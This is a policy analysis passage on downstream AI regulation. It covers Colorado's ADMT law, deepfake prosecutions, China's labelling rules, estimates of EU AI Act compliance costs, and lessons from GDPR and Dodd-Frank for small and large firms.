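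Colorado adopted its final rules in late November 2026. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI then had 28 days to ask for an injunction, and that the attorney general cannot enforce the law until the court rules on such a request. Companies must therefore comply from January 1, but no one knows when enforcement can begin. Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override even the narrower version of the law. Colorado's experience is good evidence about the politics of downstream rules, but more than two and a half years after the first law it provides no evidence about their effects.

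### Punishing users

Criminal law can target the person who causes harm without requiring paperwork from everyone else. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. The act also regulates platforms, which must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission has been able to enforce the removal requirement since May 2026.

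Prosecutors have also targeted the sites that publish the images. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized several that carried forged nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). A seizure takes a site offline, but the images may already be elsewhere, and the people who made them still have their tools.

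The largest response so far targeted one company, xAI, after users of its Grok chatbot made sexual images of real people. Biometric Update reports that 37 American attorneys general took some form of action against xAI, French police raided the offices of its social network X, and two British regulators opened investigations. Grok ran on xAI's servers, so the company could change what the chatbot produced. Investigators pursued xAI because it was the one party that could stop thousands of users at once, even though the users had committed the offences.

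Britain has gone further than the United States by extending criminal law to the tools. Its law on child abuse images has long covered "pseudo-photographs", including data that can be converted into them, and Gorwa and Veale think some generative models would qualify. In February 2025 the government announced an offence of making, possessing or distributing AI tools designed to produce such images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Parliament has also passed a ban on distributing tools for making fake nudes, but the ban had not taken effect when *Transformer* reported on it in June 2026.

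These offences depend on a tool's purpose. That purpose is easy to prove for a file named after an actress and built for a pornographic image model. It is much harder to prove for the general image editors that AI Forensics tested, because they also have ordinary uses, such as editing holiday pictures, even though seven of the nine would undress a stranger in a photo. A prosecutor would have to prove that the maker designed the tool for abuse, whereas a duty on the host to filter the tool's output would not require that proof.

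### China's labelling rules

China has spread a single duty over more layers than any of the American laws. Rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with three other agencies took effect on September 1, 2025. Each layer has a different part in labelling AI-generated content:

- **Generating services** must add a label that people can see or hear, plus hidden data in the file that identifies the source.
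- **Platforms** must look for the hidden data in what users upload and warn viewers that the content is, or may be, AI-made.
- **App stores** must ask whether an app generates content with AI and check its labelling.
- **Users** must declare AI-made content when they post it, and nobody may remove or forge a label.

Each layer can catch some failures in the others. If a user fails to declare a video, the platform may still find the hidden data, and an app store has a reason to refuse an app whose service doesn't add that data. A platform can also check files automatically, which a city inspector cannot do with an employer's hiring process. The weak point is content that enters the system without hidden data, such as a screenshot or the output of an open-weight model on a home computer. Services may also supply an unlabelled file at a user's request if they keep a record of it and the user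 accepts responsibility for labelling it.

Chinese regulators usually report enforcement as totals of deleted posts and punished accounts. These totals are evidence that officials are active, but they don't measure the share of unlabelled content that officials miss. A better test would be to upload unlabelled AI files to the main platforms and count how many get a warning, much as the New York students counted audits.

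### Which duties people checked

| Duty | Who can see a violation | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories' own bans on sexual deepfakes | Anyone who searches the site | Removals after press reports; many models stay or return |
| Payment companies' terms | The payment company | Civitai and Tensor.Art changed their policies |
| New York's hiring-tool audits | Often only the employer | 18 of 391 employers posted one |
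| Colorado's duties on deployers | The person affected, if the deployer notifies them | Not yet enforceable |
| Bans on publishing sexual deepfakes | The victim and the public | Seized websites; investigations of X and xAI |

Visibility explains much, but not all, of the difference. Anyone could see the deepfake models on Hugging Face, and many stayed there because removing them was voluntary and the company risked little beyond bad publicity by leaving them up. Civitai acted when its income was at risk. In New York, the threat was weak and violations were also hard to see.

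A shortage of inspectors is a less convincing explanation than it first appears, because outsiders can do this work with little effort when the evidence is public. Each of the 155 students had to check only two or three employers, and AI Forensics tested nine popular tools with one prompt. But New York lacks a list of the employers that use hiring software. The companies that sell the software already have one, because they invoice their customers. Requiring perhaps a few dozen vendors to report their New York customers would give the city the names without adding paperwork for employers.

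## Estimates of what compliance costs firms of different sizes

Employers and small AI firms often object to downstream duties because of the paperwork, but reliable figures on what it costs are scarce. Many of the numbers come from one study that the European Commission ordered before it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Lobbyists, journalists and academics have since repeated two of them, 17% and €400,000, often without stating the assumptions behind them.

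### The 17% figure

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated compliance costs for a hypothetical AI product that cost €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks that each of five planned requirements would create and estimated the time for each, using tables that German government statisticians developed to measure administrative burdens. They valued the time at €32 an hour, then added the cost of extra staff and outside services.

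| Requirement | Cost per product |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277, or 17.2% of €170,000 |

The total applies to a firm that does none of this work. Most firms already test their products and keep some records, and they get faster with practice. Renda and colleagues allowed for both and expected the cost to fall by about 36% by 2025, to €18,629, or 11%.

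Other assumptions make the estimate too low. It leaves out most legal and consultancy fees, which matter most to firms without their own lawyers. Most experts at a workshop on the study thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. Doubling the pay for the staff time and the extra employee would bring the total to about €53,000, or 31% of the development cost. The study calls the €29,277 an annual cost but compares it with a one-time development cost, so compliance for a product that stays on sale for years could cost much more than 17% of the development cost.

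The percentage also depends heavily on the €170,000 development cost. If a firm adapted an open-weight model for €20,000, the same compliance work would cost almost one and a half times as much as the product. The amount in euros is therefore more useful than the percentage for small downstream developers.

### How the figures spread

Center for Data Innovation's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (July 2021) estimated that the law would cost €31 billion over five years. That matches the sum of the highest yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 in a study led by the think tank CEPS. Those figures assume that every AI system in Europe is high-risk and that no firm already does any of the required work. CEPS's reply, *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), objected to both assumptions. The study expected about 10% of systems to be high-risk. With that share and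 an allowance for work firms already do, its figures for the same five years total €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion if an outside body also examines every high-risk product.

The €400,000 figure is for a *quality management system*, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. Renda and colleagues relied on Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, who estimated the costs for a company with 100 employees launching one medical device. Setting up the system, having it audited and certifying the product would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. Six of the eleven people at the workshop who answered a survey about these numbers considered them the most realistic.

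CEPS complained that the Center had probably added the two upper figures together, but the study's own first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450 also combines them. The Center's mistake was applying the total to too small a firm. According to Tech Monitor, it used €400,000 for a business with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. The study's range for 50 employees is €216,000 to €319,000, or €159,000 to €202,000 for a firm that already has a quality system.

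ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reported that Commission staff thought counting the cost of such a system would be "misleading" because most companies making AI have one. This may be true of established medical device makers. But Renda and colleagues expected small firms to be less likely to have one, so the objection is weakest for small firms, which are at the centre of the dispute.

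Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, applied the estimate to a firm with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, and concluded that its profits would fall by 40%. That is correct for the first year if the firm pays the full €400,000. In later years, maintenance would take about 7% of the same profit. He called €10 million the average turnover of a small or medium-sized European firm, which seems high, since the Center had used it as the upper limit for a small business.

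Even after the corrections, Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, give costs of "up to 17%" and as high as €400,000, without mentioning the 100 employees. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of the industry group DIGITALEUROPE, has the same total in its headline as the Center's report, although that doesn't prove the figure came from there.

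### Frontier models

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the strictest rules for general-purpose models that the European Parliament had proposed, known as Article 28b. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wanted binding rules for large models. Its calculation has three parts:

- **Internal evaluation.** Five extra employees work for three months at San Francisco salaries, and a third longer for each tenfold increase in training compute.
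- **External evaluation.** Outside experts charge $3,000 a day for ten days a month. The chance that a model fails and needs a second evaluation rises from 10% at 10^24 FLOP to 90% at 10^26.
- **Documentation and quality management.** These cost €360,000 for any model, a figure based on the 2021 impact assessment.

The next table gives the results. The amounts in the third column are sums of the three parts.

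| Training compute | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Investment grows about 33-fold from the first row to the last, while the compliance cost less than doubles. The percentage therefore falls mostly because compliance is treated as a nearly fixed cost.

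The percentages look small partly because the investment includes €41 million in staff costs, whatever the model's size, and the full price of chips that a company would also use for other models. If a developer instead rented H100s at $2 an hour, a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $11 million, and the compliance share would rise from 0.42% to nearly 2%. That is still modest for a company that can afford the run. The estimate leaves out the cost of protecting model weights and reporting incidents, which the final Act requires for models with systemic risk, but The Future Society also priced evaluations that the Act does not require for smaller models.

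### Official American estimates

California and New York do not appear to have published estimates of what SB 53 or the RAISE Act costs developers. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 covers the state's own costs, such as enforcing the whistleblower rules. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) also focused mainly on public spending in its review of a proposed ballot measure to create a commission overseeing frontier developers. It expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, funded mostly by fees, assessments and penalties. If ten companies shared a $30 million budget equally, each would pay $3 million, about twice what The Future Society expects a developer to spend on compliance for a model of 10^26 FLOP.

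The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that the reporting rule it proposed in 2024 would take the covered companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, and it expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, divides the hours by 15 to get an average of 333 per company. If the rule covered only five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours. Three business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told BIS that 5,000 hours was far too low, but the rule never took effect, so there are no actual hours to compare with the estimate.

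California also estimated the cost of new privacy rules, some of which apply to businesses that use automated tools for important decisions. Assessing privacy risks would take a business 120 hours in the first year and cost $6,768, at a blended rate of $56.40 an hour. Notifying people about automated decisions and letting them opt out would cost another $21,874 to $32,810. These amounts are small for most of the businesses covered, but the state expected the two rules to cost about $1 billion in the first year because they could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses. The 5,000 hours under the federal rule would cost only $0.5 million, even at a lawyer's rate of about $100 an hour. Each company would have about as much work under the federal rule as under the two California rules together, so nearly all of the difference in total cost comes from the number of firms.

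### Asking chatbots to estimate the hours

Rinehart suspected that the official figures were too low, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours required.

| Rule, first year | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment | 120 hours | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 hours | 80–300 | 450–730 |
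| Federal reporting rule | 333 hours | 280 | 1,140 (Claude); 380 (Grok) |

The table only weakly supports his conclusion that officials systematically underestimate the burden. ChatGPT's range for risk assessments includes the official figure, and its estimate for the federal rule is below the official one. Claude's 1,140 hours would match the official total if four or five companies had to report instead of 15.

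The chatbots' estimates are weak evidence even where they agree. None of the chatbots had records from a firm that had complied, and Rinehart did not test them on an older rule with a known cost. Their training data probably includes similar industry complaints and consultants' sales material, so their estimates are not independent. Rinehart cites research that used language models to simulate 1,052 people, but those models worked from long interviews with the people they simulated. He admits that all such estimates are "heroic".

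His evidence against the official method is stronger. In 2018 the GAO reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. The official figures for AI rules could therefore be badly wrong, but the chatbots don't show by how much or in which direction.

### Certification and the shortage of assessors

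Some firms will also have to pay an outsider to check their work. Renda and colleagues estimated that examining one AI product would cost €16,800 to €23,000. The higher figure consists of €4,800 for the firm's own paperwork and €18,200 for 53 hours of the assessor's time. By comparison, a basic French IT security certificate costs €25,000 to €35,000 and takes about three months.

Certifying a whole quality system costs more. Auditors charge about €1,550 a day, and the first audit could take up to 42 days, or €65,100. Auditing the firm's information security would add €32,550, and yearly audits about €9,000. These estimates are older than ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI published in 2023, so they are only a rough guide to the price of a certificate under it. Renda and colleagues allowed about €100 for buying a copy of a standard.

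Adapting to standards also takes time. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts about 35 planned technical standards for the AI Act and says a firm needs 6 to 12 months to implement one. No firm is likely to need all 35, but a small firm may have the same engineer working on several. The article called for a delay of at least 12 months, and the Digital Omnibus later gave sellers of systems for listed uses 16 months.

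A shortage of assessors may be a bigger problem than their fees. *Notified bodies*, the organisations that European governments authorise to certify products, told Renda and colleagues that they rarely examine individual software products, because nobody can test software exhaustively and they fear liability for a missed defect. According to the study, qualified bodies are in "extremely short supply". It predicts high prices in the first years but does not estimate the cost of delays. A firm expecting €50,000 a month in sales from a product would lose €150,000 during a three-month delay, several times the cost of the examination.

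The shortage will affect some firms much more than others. Under the final Act, sellers of most systems for listed uses, including hiring tools, can check their own compliance. Makers of products such as medical devices often need a notified body, and they can't sell until it finishes its assessment. A frontier developer that has signed the European code can go ahead without an outside evaluator if it can't find a qualified one. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would require only the largest developers to hire licensed assessors, and those developers could easily outbid a small firm for the same experts.

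### What small firms report, and the free tools they use

Surveys of small firms can so far measure only what they expect to pay under the high-risk rules, because those rules don't start until December 2027. Renda and colleagues analysed the 408 position papers submitted to the Commission's 2020 consultation. Only 46 (11%) mentioned compliance costs in general, and 29 (7%) mentioned administrative burdens. This is weak evidence that firms were unconcerned, since the papers came from many kinds of organisation and there was no draft law whose costs they could estimate. In later interviews, some people said their companies might avoid making regulated AI products to save the expense.

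Surveys taken after a law takes effect can also disagree. Renda and colleagues collected several on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law. In one from 2019, 51% of small businesses had spent €1,000 to €50,000 on compliance. In another, 74% of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than $100,000, but that survey came from DataGrail, which sells privacy software and benefits when firms believe compliance is expensive. Intellera (2022), a consultancy, warned that compliance costs could cripple small firms under the AI Act, but its paper is not independent evidence because it built on the same 2021 study.

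Free online tools might reduce these costs. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 tools meant to help firms work out what the Act requires. They gave eight of the tools the same six invented cases, including a program that screens job applications and an email spam filter, and analysed the 48 resulting reports. They also found a chatbot that first classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected.

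Ten of the 12 tools covered the test for high-risk systems, but only four or five covered each of the detailed duties that follow, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties account for most of the expense. In the Commission's study, human oversight, robustness and accuracy make up 63% of the €29,277. A free tool can therefore save a firm an hour with a lawyer, but little of the engineering work.

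About 65% of the sentences in the reports contained words such as "may" or "if". Some of that caution is appropriate, because the answer often depends on facts the tool doesn't have. Tao and colleagues warn that firms relying on these tools could wrongly believe they comply. The researchers did not establish the legally correct answer to every question, so their study is better evidence of what the tools leave out than of how often they are wrong.

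### Costs as a share of revenue

The table below applies these estimates to three invented companies. A small downstream developer has 20 employees, €2 million in revenue and one product. A mid-sized lab has 40 employees and €30 million in revenue, and trains one new model a year using 4 × 10^25 FLOP, like the startup in the earlier comparison of triggers. A large platform has €100 billion in revenue and trains five models a year using 10^26 FLOP each. All the shares are calculated from the estimates and these company figures, treating one dollar as equal to one euro.

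| Company | Full model duties for everyone | Tiered model duties | One high-risk product, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small downstream developer | €0.82 million (41%) | €7,000–€33,000 (0.3–1.6%) | €216,000–€298,000 (11–15%) |
| Mid-sized lab | €0.98–€1.41 million (3.3–4.7%) | €0.36 million (1.2%) | €235,000–€331,000 (0.8–1.1%) |
| Large platform | €7.1 million (0.007%) | €7.1 million (0.007%) | Up to €431,000 (0.0004%) |

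The first column of costs uses The Future Society's estimates, with its lowest figure for the small firm. In the tiered column, the platform keeps the full duties and the lab only has to provide documentation. That resembles SB 53, under which developers that meet only the compute threshold must publish what the California State Assembly calls a high-level transparency report. The small firm writes one risk assessment, which takes between 120 hours, California's official figure, and 580 hours, the chatbots' highest figure. The last column adds the €29,277 for the five requirements to the cost of a new quality system and certification, scaled to the number of employees as Renda and colleagues suggest. For the platform, it uses their figure for 100 employees, the largest size they covered.

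Tiering cuts the small firm's burden from 41% of revenue to less than 2% and makes no difference to the platform. It also reduces the harm from errors in the estimates. If the full model duties cost ten times as much as The Future Society expects, the platform would still spend less than 0.1% of its revenue, but the lab would spend a third or more.

The high-risk rules are harder on the small firm because they depend on the product's purpose, not the company's size. After the first year, the firm would still spend about €101,000 a year, or 5% of revenue, including €62,400 for one full-time employee to keep the quality system up to date. The Act's simpler paperwork for small firms would reduce the total somewhat. Participants in the Commission's workshop suggested letting them share systems and pointed to Singapore, which subsidises small firms' testing. If four firms shared the compliance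 employee, the yearly cost would fall to about €54,000 each, or 2.7% of revenue, with no change to the safety rules.

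## What earlier regulation did to small and large firms

A cost estimate can't show whether a small firm would absorb the expense, raise its prices, drop the product or close. AI laws are too new to show this either, so the nearest evidence comes from older laws. The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, is the best-studied case of a duty spread over many firms. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, set duties that depend on a firm's size.

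The EU enacted the GDPR in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. It covers any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever it is based. Jiménez Hernández, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, estimates that the law affects more than 20 million firms and notes that it sets no minimum size. Firms must keep records of how they use personal data, secure it, report breaches, and correct or delete it on request. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger.

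### Websites and their suppliers

A news site typically relies on outside companies, or vendors, to sell advertising space, count visitors and host videos. Many vendors receive personal data, and each one that does adds to the site's legal risk. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, used software to open the home pages of more than 27,000 popular sites as a visitor from France would see them, and recorded which vendors the browser contacted. They did this 14 times between late May and early December 2018, starting just before the enforcement date.

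Within a week, the average number of vendors per site had fallen from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so the market became more concentrated, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

| Change since just before enforcement | After one week | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per site, all types | −15% | Back to the starting level |
| Vendors per site, advertising | −24% | −6% |
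| Concentration, all types | +17% | Back to the starting level |
| Concentration, advertising | +25% | +6% |

A large vendor's share can rise without winning new customers. Suppose 100 sites use Google's service and 40 use a small rival's. If 20 sites drop the rival and none drop Google, Google's share of the links rises from 71% to 83%, and the concentration index rises from 0.59 to 0.72. Google and Facebook accounted for the increase in concentration that Johnson and colleagues measured. The increase didn't depend on whether a site asked visitors for consent, so it probably came from site owners' choices. The owners may have thought the large vendors were legally safer or just better, but the data can't separate these reasons.

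The recovery by the end of 2018 has two possible explanations. Regulators fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020, so sites may have decided it was safe to bring vendors back. Vendor use had also been growing for years, including by 6% in the year before enforcement, and this growth could have hidden a lasting effect of the law. A comparison group would help settle the question, but Johnson and colleagues could not find a clean one because American sites also changed how they treated European visitors. Their one-week figures are therefore more reliable than their evidence that the effect faded.

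Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. After the GDPR took effect, even sites with audiences outside the EU cut their connections to web technology vendors. Market concentration rose, and most vendors lost market share.

### Apps that disappeared and apps that never appeared

The effects on smartphone apps were larger and lasted longer. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019. About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter before GDPR took effect, and around 600,000 left in the quarter when enforcement began. By the end of 2018, the store had almost a third fewer apps than a year earlier.

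The apps that left made up about a third of the apps in the store but only about 3.3% of usage. The fall in new apps did more damage. Entry dropped by 47%, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations dropped by 40%. If developers had given up only on their weakest ideas, the number of successful new apps would hardly have changed. Apparently they could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the cost of regulation deterred many good projects along with the unpromising ones.

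Janßen and colleagues estimate that if entry stayed this low, consumer surplus from apps would eventually fall by about 32%. The loss would be about 13% if people switch between apps much more easily than the main estimate assumes.

Some of the evidence clearly points to the law as the cause. Among apps that asked for access to sensitive data, such as contacts or location, 30% left within a quarter of enforcement, compared with 16% of those that asked for none. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. New entries to Apple's store also fell by about half, so a change in Google's policies is unlikely to explain the drop.

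Comparing countries is less helpful, because 42% of apps from EU developers left the store in the year after the law took effect, but so did 38% to 50% of apps from each of six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the law affected developers everywhere, which is plausible because their apps could reach European users. A worldwide slump in the app business would produce the same pattern, though it would not easily explain why so many apps left in the quarter enforcement began. The law's link to the drop in new apps is less certain, because the number of new apps had already started to fall in the second half of 2017, though developers may have been anticipating the law.

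This effect had not faded by 2020, when about 60,000 new apps entered Google's store each quarter, compared with about 200,000 before the law. The study counts apps instead of companies, so it can't show how many small firms closed. The law also achieved some of its aims, since the share of new apps that asked for sensitive data fell from about 50% to 44%, although part of that fall continued an earlier trend.

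### Data storage and production costs

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has a better comparison group. It uses monthly records from a large cloud provider for 2015 to 2021 to compare firms that operated only in the EU with similar American firms in the same industries. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than the American ones and used 15% less computing. A chart in *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the study, shows the storage gap widening steadily to about 35% after seven quarters, which is larger than the paper's current estimate.

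Demirer and colleagues then worked out how much more expensive data must have become to make firms cut back this much.

| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in total variable costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

The figures in the second column are much smaller because data accounts for only 23% of what firms spend on storing and processing information, which is itself a small part of their total costs. Even so, the increases add up to about €18.1 billion a year across the EU firms in these industries.

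Data costs rose less for larger firms. But the study measures only variable costs, which grow with the amount of data a firm handles, and leaves out the fixed costs, such as legal advice, that burden small firms most. An increase of 0.1% to 0.6% is therefore a reasonable estimate for a typical firm's running costs, but a small firm's total burden could be higher. Studies of profits and sales, such as a 2024 paper by Frey and Presidente, can complement these figures because profits also reflect fixed costs.

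### Lines drawn by size

Dodd-Frank took a different approach from the GDPR. It kept common safety rules for every bank holding company (a company that owns banks) and added stricter ones for those with more than $50 billion in assets (Friedman and Heinle, 2019). Congress set the threshold and left the details to the Federal Reserve. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for most of the stricter rules to $250 billion.

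Critics often say Dodd-Frank burdened community banks, which are small local lenders. Any direct burden must have come from the parts of the law that applied to small banks too, because community banks were far below the $50 billion threshold for the extra rules on large banks. A size tier protects small firms only from the duties in the tier above them. An AI law could likewise exempt small firms from safety frameworks and audits and still burden them with a reporting duty that applies to everyone.

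A tier can also discourage growth. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank earns 1% a year on its assets and that crossing the $50 billion line costs it $60 million a year. It earns $490 million at $49 billion in assets, but only $450 million at $51 billion after the new cost. The bank is better off staying at $49 billion unless it can grow past $55 billion. It might therefore stop lending, or merge with another bank to cross the line in one step. This is a prediction from the incentives, not a measured effect. Researchers could test it by counting banks of each size. An unusual cluster just under the line that disappeared when Congress raised the line would be strong evidence that the rule had held banks back.

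The same calculation suggests that California's $500 million revenue threshold should have little effect on growth. The earlier estimate put compliance for a model of 10^26 FLOP at about €1.4 million, which a company with a 10% profit margin could cover with about €14 million in extra revenue. The FRONTIER Act's top tier could affect growth more if licensed assessors are expensive.

Tiers also affect lobbying. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Friedman and Heinle's theoretical work implies that uniform rules usually reduce lobbying, although they can also push firms into coalitions. A size threshold gives each company near it its own reason to lobby, because a small change in the number could exempt it. *Lobbying with Lawyers* offers evidence that firms can benefit from participating in rulemaking. Banks that commented on the Federal Reserve's Dodd-Frank rules had somewhat better stock returns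 when the rules came out than banks that did not, a difference worth about $7 billion in total. The banks with the most to gain may also have been the ones that commented, so the comments may not explain the whole difference.

### Why large firms sometimes ask for regulation

When Congress considered giving the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco in 2009, Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the bill, and smaller rivals such as Lorillard opposed it. Critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Macedoni and Weinberger (2026) argue in *Lobbying for Regulations* that this pattern is common. In their model, a rule with a fixed cost hurts every firm directly but also drives the least profitable ones out of business, and the survivors take over their customers.

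Suppose a rule costs every firm $2 million a year. Fifty small firms that each earn $1 million a year would close. If the market leader gains customers worth $10 million in profit, it ends up $8 million better off. By contrast, a tax on each unit sold gives neither large nor small firms a reason to support regulation in the model.

Macedoni and Weinberger tested the idea on more than 20,000 American lobbying reports. Among firms with the same amount of physical capital, those at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules than those at the 25th. The link was stronger in concentrated industries and in those where compliance costs are mostly fixed, as the model predicts. Firms with a lot of debt or specialised equipment tended to oppose regulation, probably because adapting would cost them more. Macedoni and Weinberger also checked whether large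 firms supported rules to shape them, advertise their quality or improve their reputation, but none of these motives explained away the effect of size.

These results depend heavily on how the researchers read the reports. American lobbying forms have no box for a company's position, and the wording can mislead. One report ends in "support", but the company was supporting a resolution to block an environmental rule. Another mentions "opposition" only because the word is in a resolution's title. For their 2024 draft, Macedoni and Weinberger classified about 3,000 reports by hand and could not determine the company's position in 1,265 of them. Among those with a clear position, 79% favoured stricter rules. The software they trained on this sample put the figure at about 97% for the larger set, which suggests that it overcounted support.

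The draft also found a much smaller effect of firm size, with a firm that had ten times the sales only about 0.3 percentage points more likely to support regulation. The two versions used different methods and a different selection of reports, and the newer estimate holds capital constant, so the results would be expected to differ. The direction of the effect therefore seems more reliable than its magnitude.

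Lobbying records also cover an unusual group of firms. Kim (2019) found that only about 12% of public companies lobby, and that they are much larger than the rest. The 2024 draft covers public companies from 1999 to 2020, so it leaves out privately owned startups and predates the laws on frontier models. A record may also show what a company wanted, but not why. A company might support a rule because it hurts rivals, because the company already complies or fears something stricter, or because its managers think the rule is right. Lowry and Volkova add that firms lobby agencies partly to supply technical information the agencies lack.

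Mercatus Center's *Industry Size and Regulation* found no significant correlation in American states between the number of restrictions on an industry and either the average size of its firms or the share of its workers at the largest ones. The number of restrictions doesn't show whom they favour, but the result is a reason to doubt that concentrated industries generally get the rules they want.

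Klement's *Companies don't always oppose regulation* connects Macedoni and Weinberger's work to AI through the example of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told the US Senate that AI companies should be regulated. The mechanism fits that example only if the regulation would impose costs on OpenAI's smaller rivals. Laws such as California's SB 53 exempt most of them, so raising rivals' costs is a poor explanation for a large developer's support for SB 53. The developer may instead prefer a rule close to its existing practice. Raising rivals' costs would be a more convincing explanation if a large developer campaigned for the same audits at every firm that fine-tunes a model.

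### How a platform can gain from a duty

A platform's simplest advantage is that it can spread fixed costs, using one compliance team and one risk assessment method for hundreds of products.

A large firm can also sell compliance to its customers. Johnson and colleagues found that websites' use of vendors specialising in privacy compliance had more than doubled by the end of 2018. These vendors were not necessarily large, but a large AI provider could do the same by including logs, documentation and output filters in the price of its model. A clinic would benefit, since doing this work itself would probably cost more. But switching providers would become harder, because a new provider might keep different records and the clinic might have to repeat its own checks. A rule requiring providers to supply the records in a standard format would preserve most of the benefit and make switching easier.

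The third advantage for large firms is the power to set terms for smaller partners. In early 2017 Google warned developers that it would limit the visibility of apps that lacked a valid privacy policy by March 15. A Google manager said the company removed more than 700,000 apps that year for breaking its policies, up from about 200,000 in 2016. Janßen and colleagues mention these removals because they could be mistaken for effects of the GDPR. The removals also show how much power a platform already has over small firms, and a legal duty to police those firms would increase that power.

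The best-measured advantage for large firms requires no strategy. Customers worried about their own liability may choose the best-known supplier, as websites may have done when they kept Google and dropped its rivals. A large AI developer could gain in the same way from a law it had opposed.

### How far these cases apply to AI

Rules that bind only frontier developers have little in common with the GDPR. App developers and clinics would have no new duties, so the main risk to competition would be among companies near the threshold. Dodd-Frank is a better comparison, and it suggests paying attention to mid-sized labs that exceed a compute threshold but have little revenue. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier could cover such labs, and the fixed costs of compliance could still matter at their size.

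The app study is the most useful warning for anyone designing a layered regime. People who fine-tune models resemble app developers because they can make a product cheaply, usually earn little from it and often can't predict whether anyone will want it. A fixed duty on every modified model would probably eliminate many that nobody uses, which would do little harm, but also prevent some that would have become popular. Regulators should therefore watch the number of successful new models more closely than the total number on Hugging Face.

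The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI rules. The GDPR results may overstate the effect of light documentation duties, because the GDPR also threatened app developers' revenue. More than two-thirds of that revenue came from advertising, which often relies on personal data, and a duty to document a model doesn't reduce sales in the same way. The results may understate the effect of the AI Act's full rules for high-risk products, which could cost a small firm more than €200,000 in the first year, far too much for most small apps.

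The website study applies fairly well to deployers. A clinic that is responsible for its chatbot cannot inspect the model, just as a website owner cannot inspect a vendor's computers, so it has a reason to buy from a famous company. Lawmakers could weaken that reason by publishing standard test results that let clinics compare small and large suppliers.

The cloud study suggests that the burden of the same duty can range from trivial to serious, depending on how much of a firm's costs go to AI. If a rule raised the cost of using AI by 22%, about as much as the GDPR raised the cost of data, a clinic's total costs would rise by less than half a percent if AI made up 2% of them. A startup's would rise by about 13% if AI made up 60%. Use-based rules would be easier to bear for ordinary businesses that use some AI than for the small companies that supply it.

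How a law sets its fines can also matter. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small but positive share of EU visitors cut more vendors than sites with mostly European audiences. They suggest this is because the GDPR bases its largest fines on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risked a large fine for little income from them. The AI Act's fines for model developers also depend on worldwide revenue. A small foreign developer with a few European customers might reasonably stop serving them, even if no regulator had contacted it.
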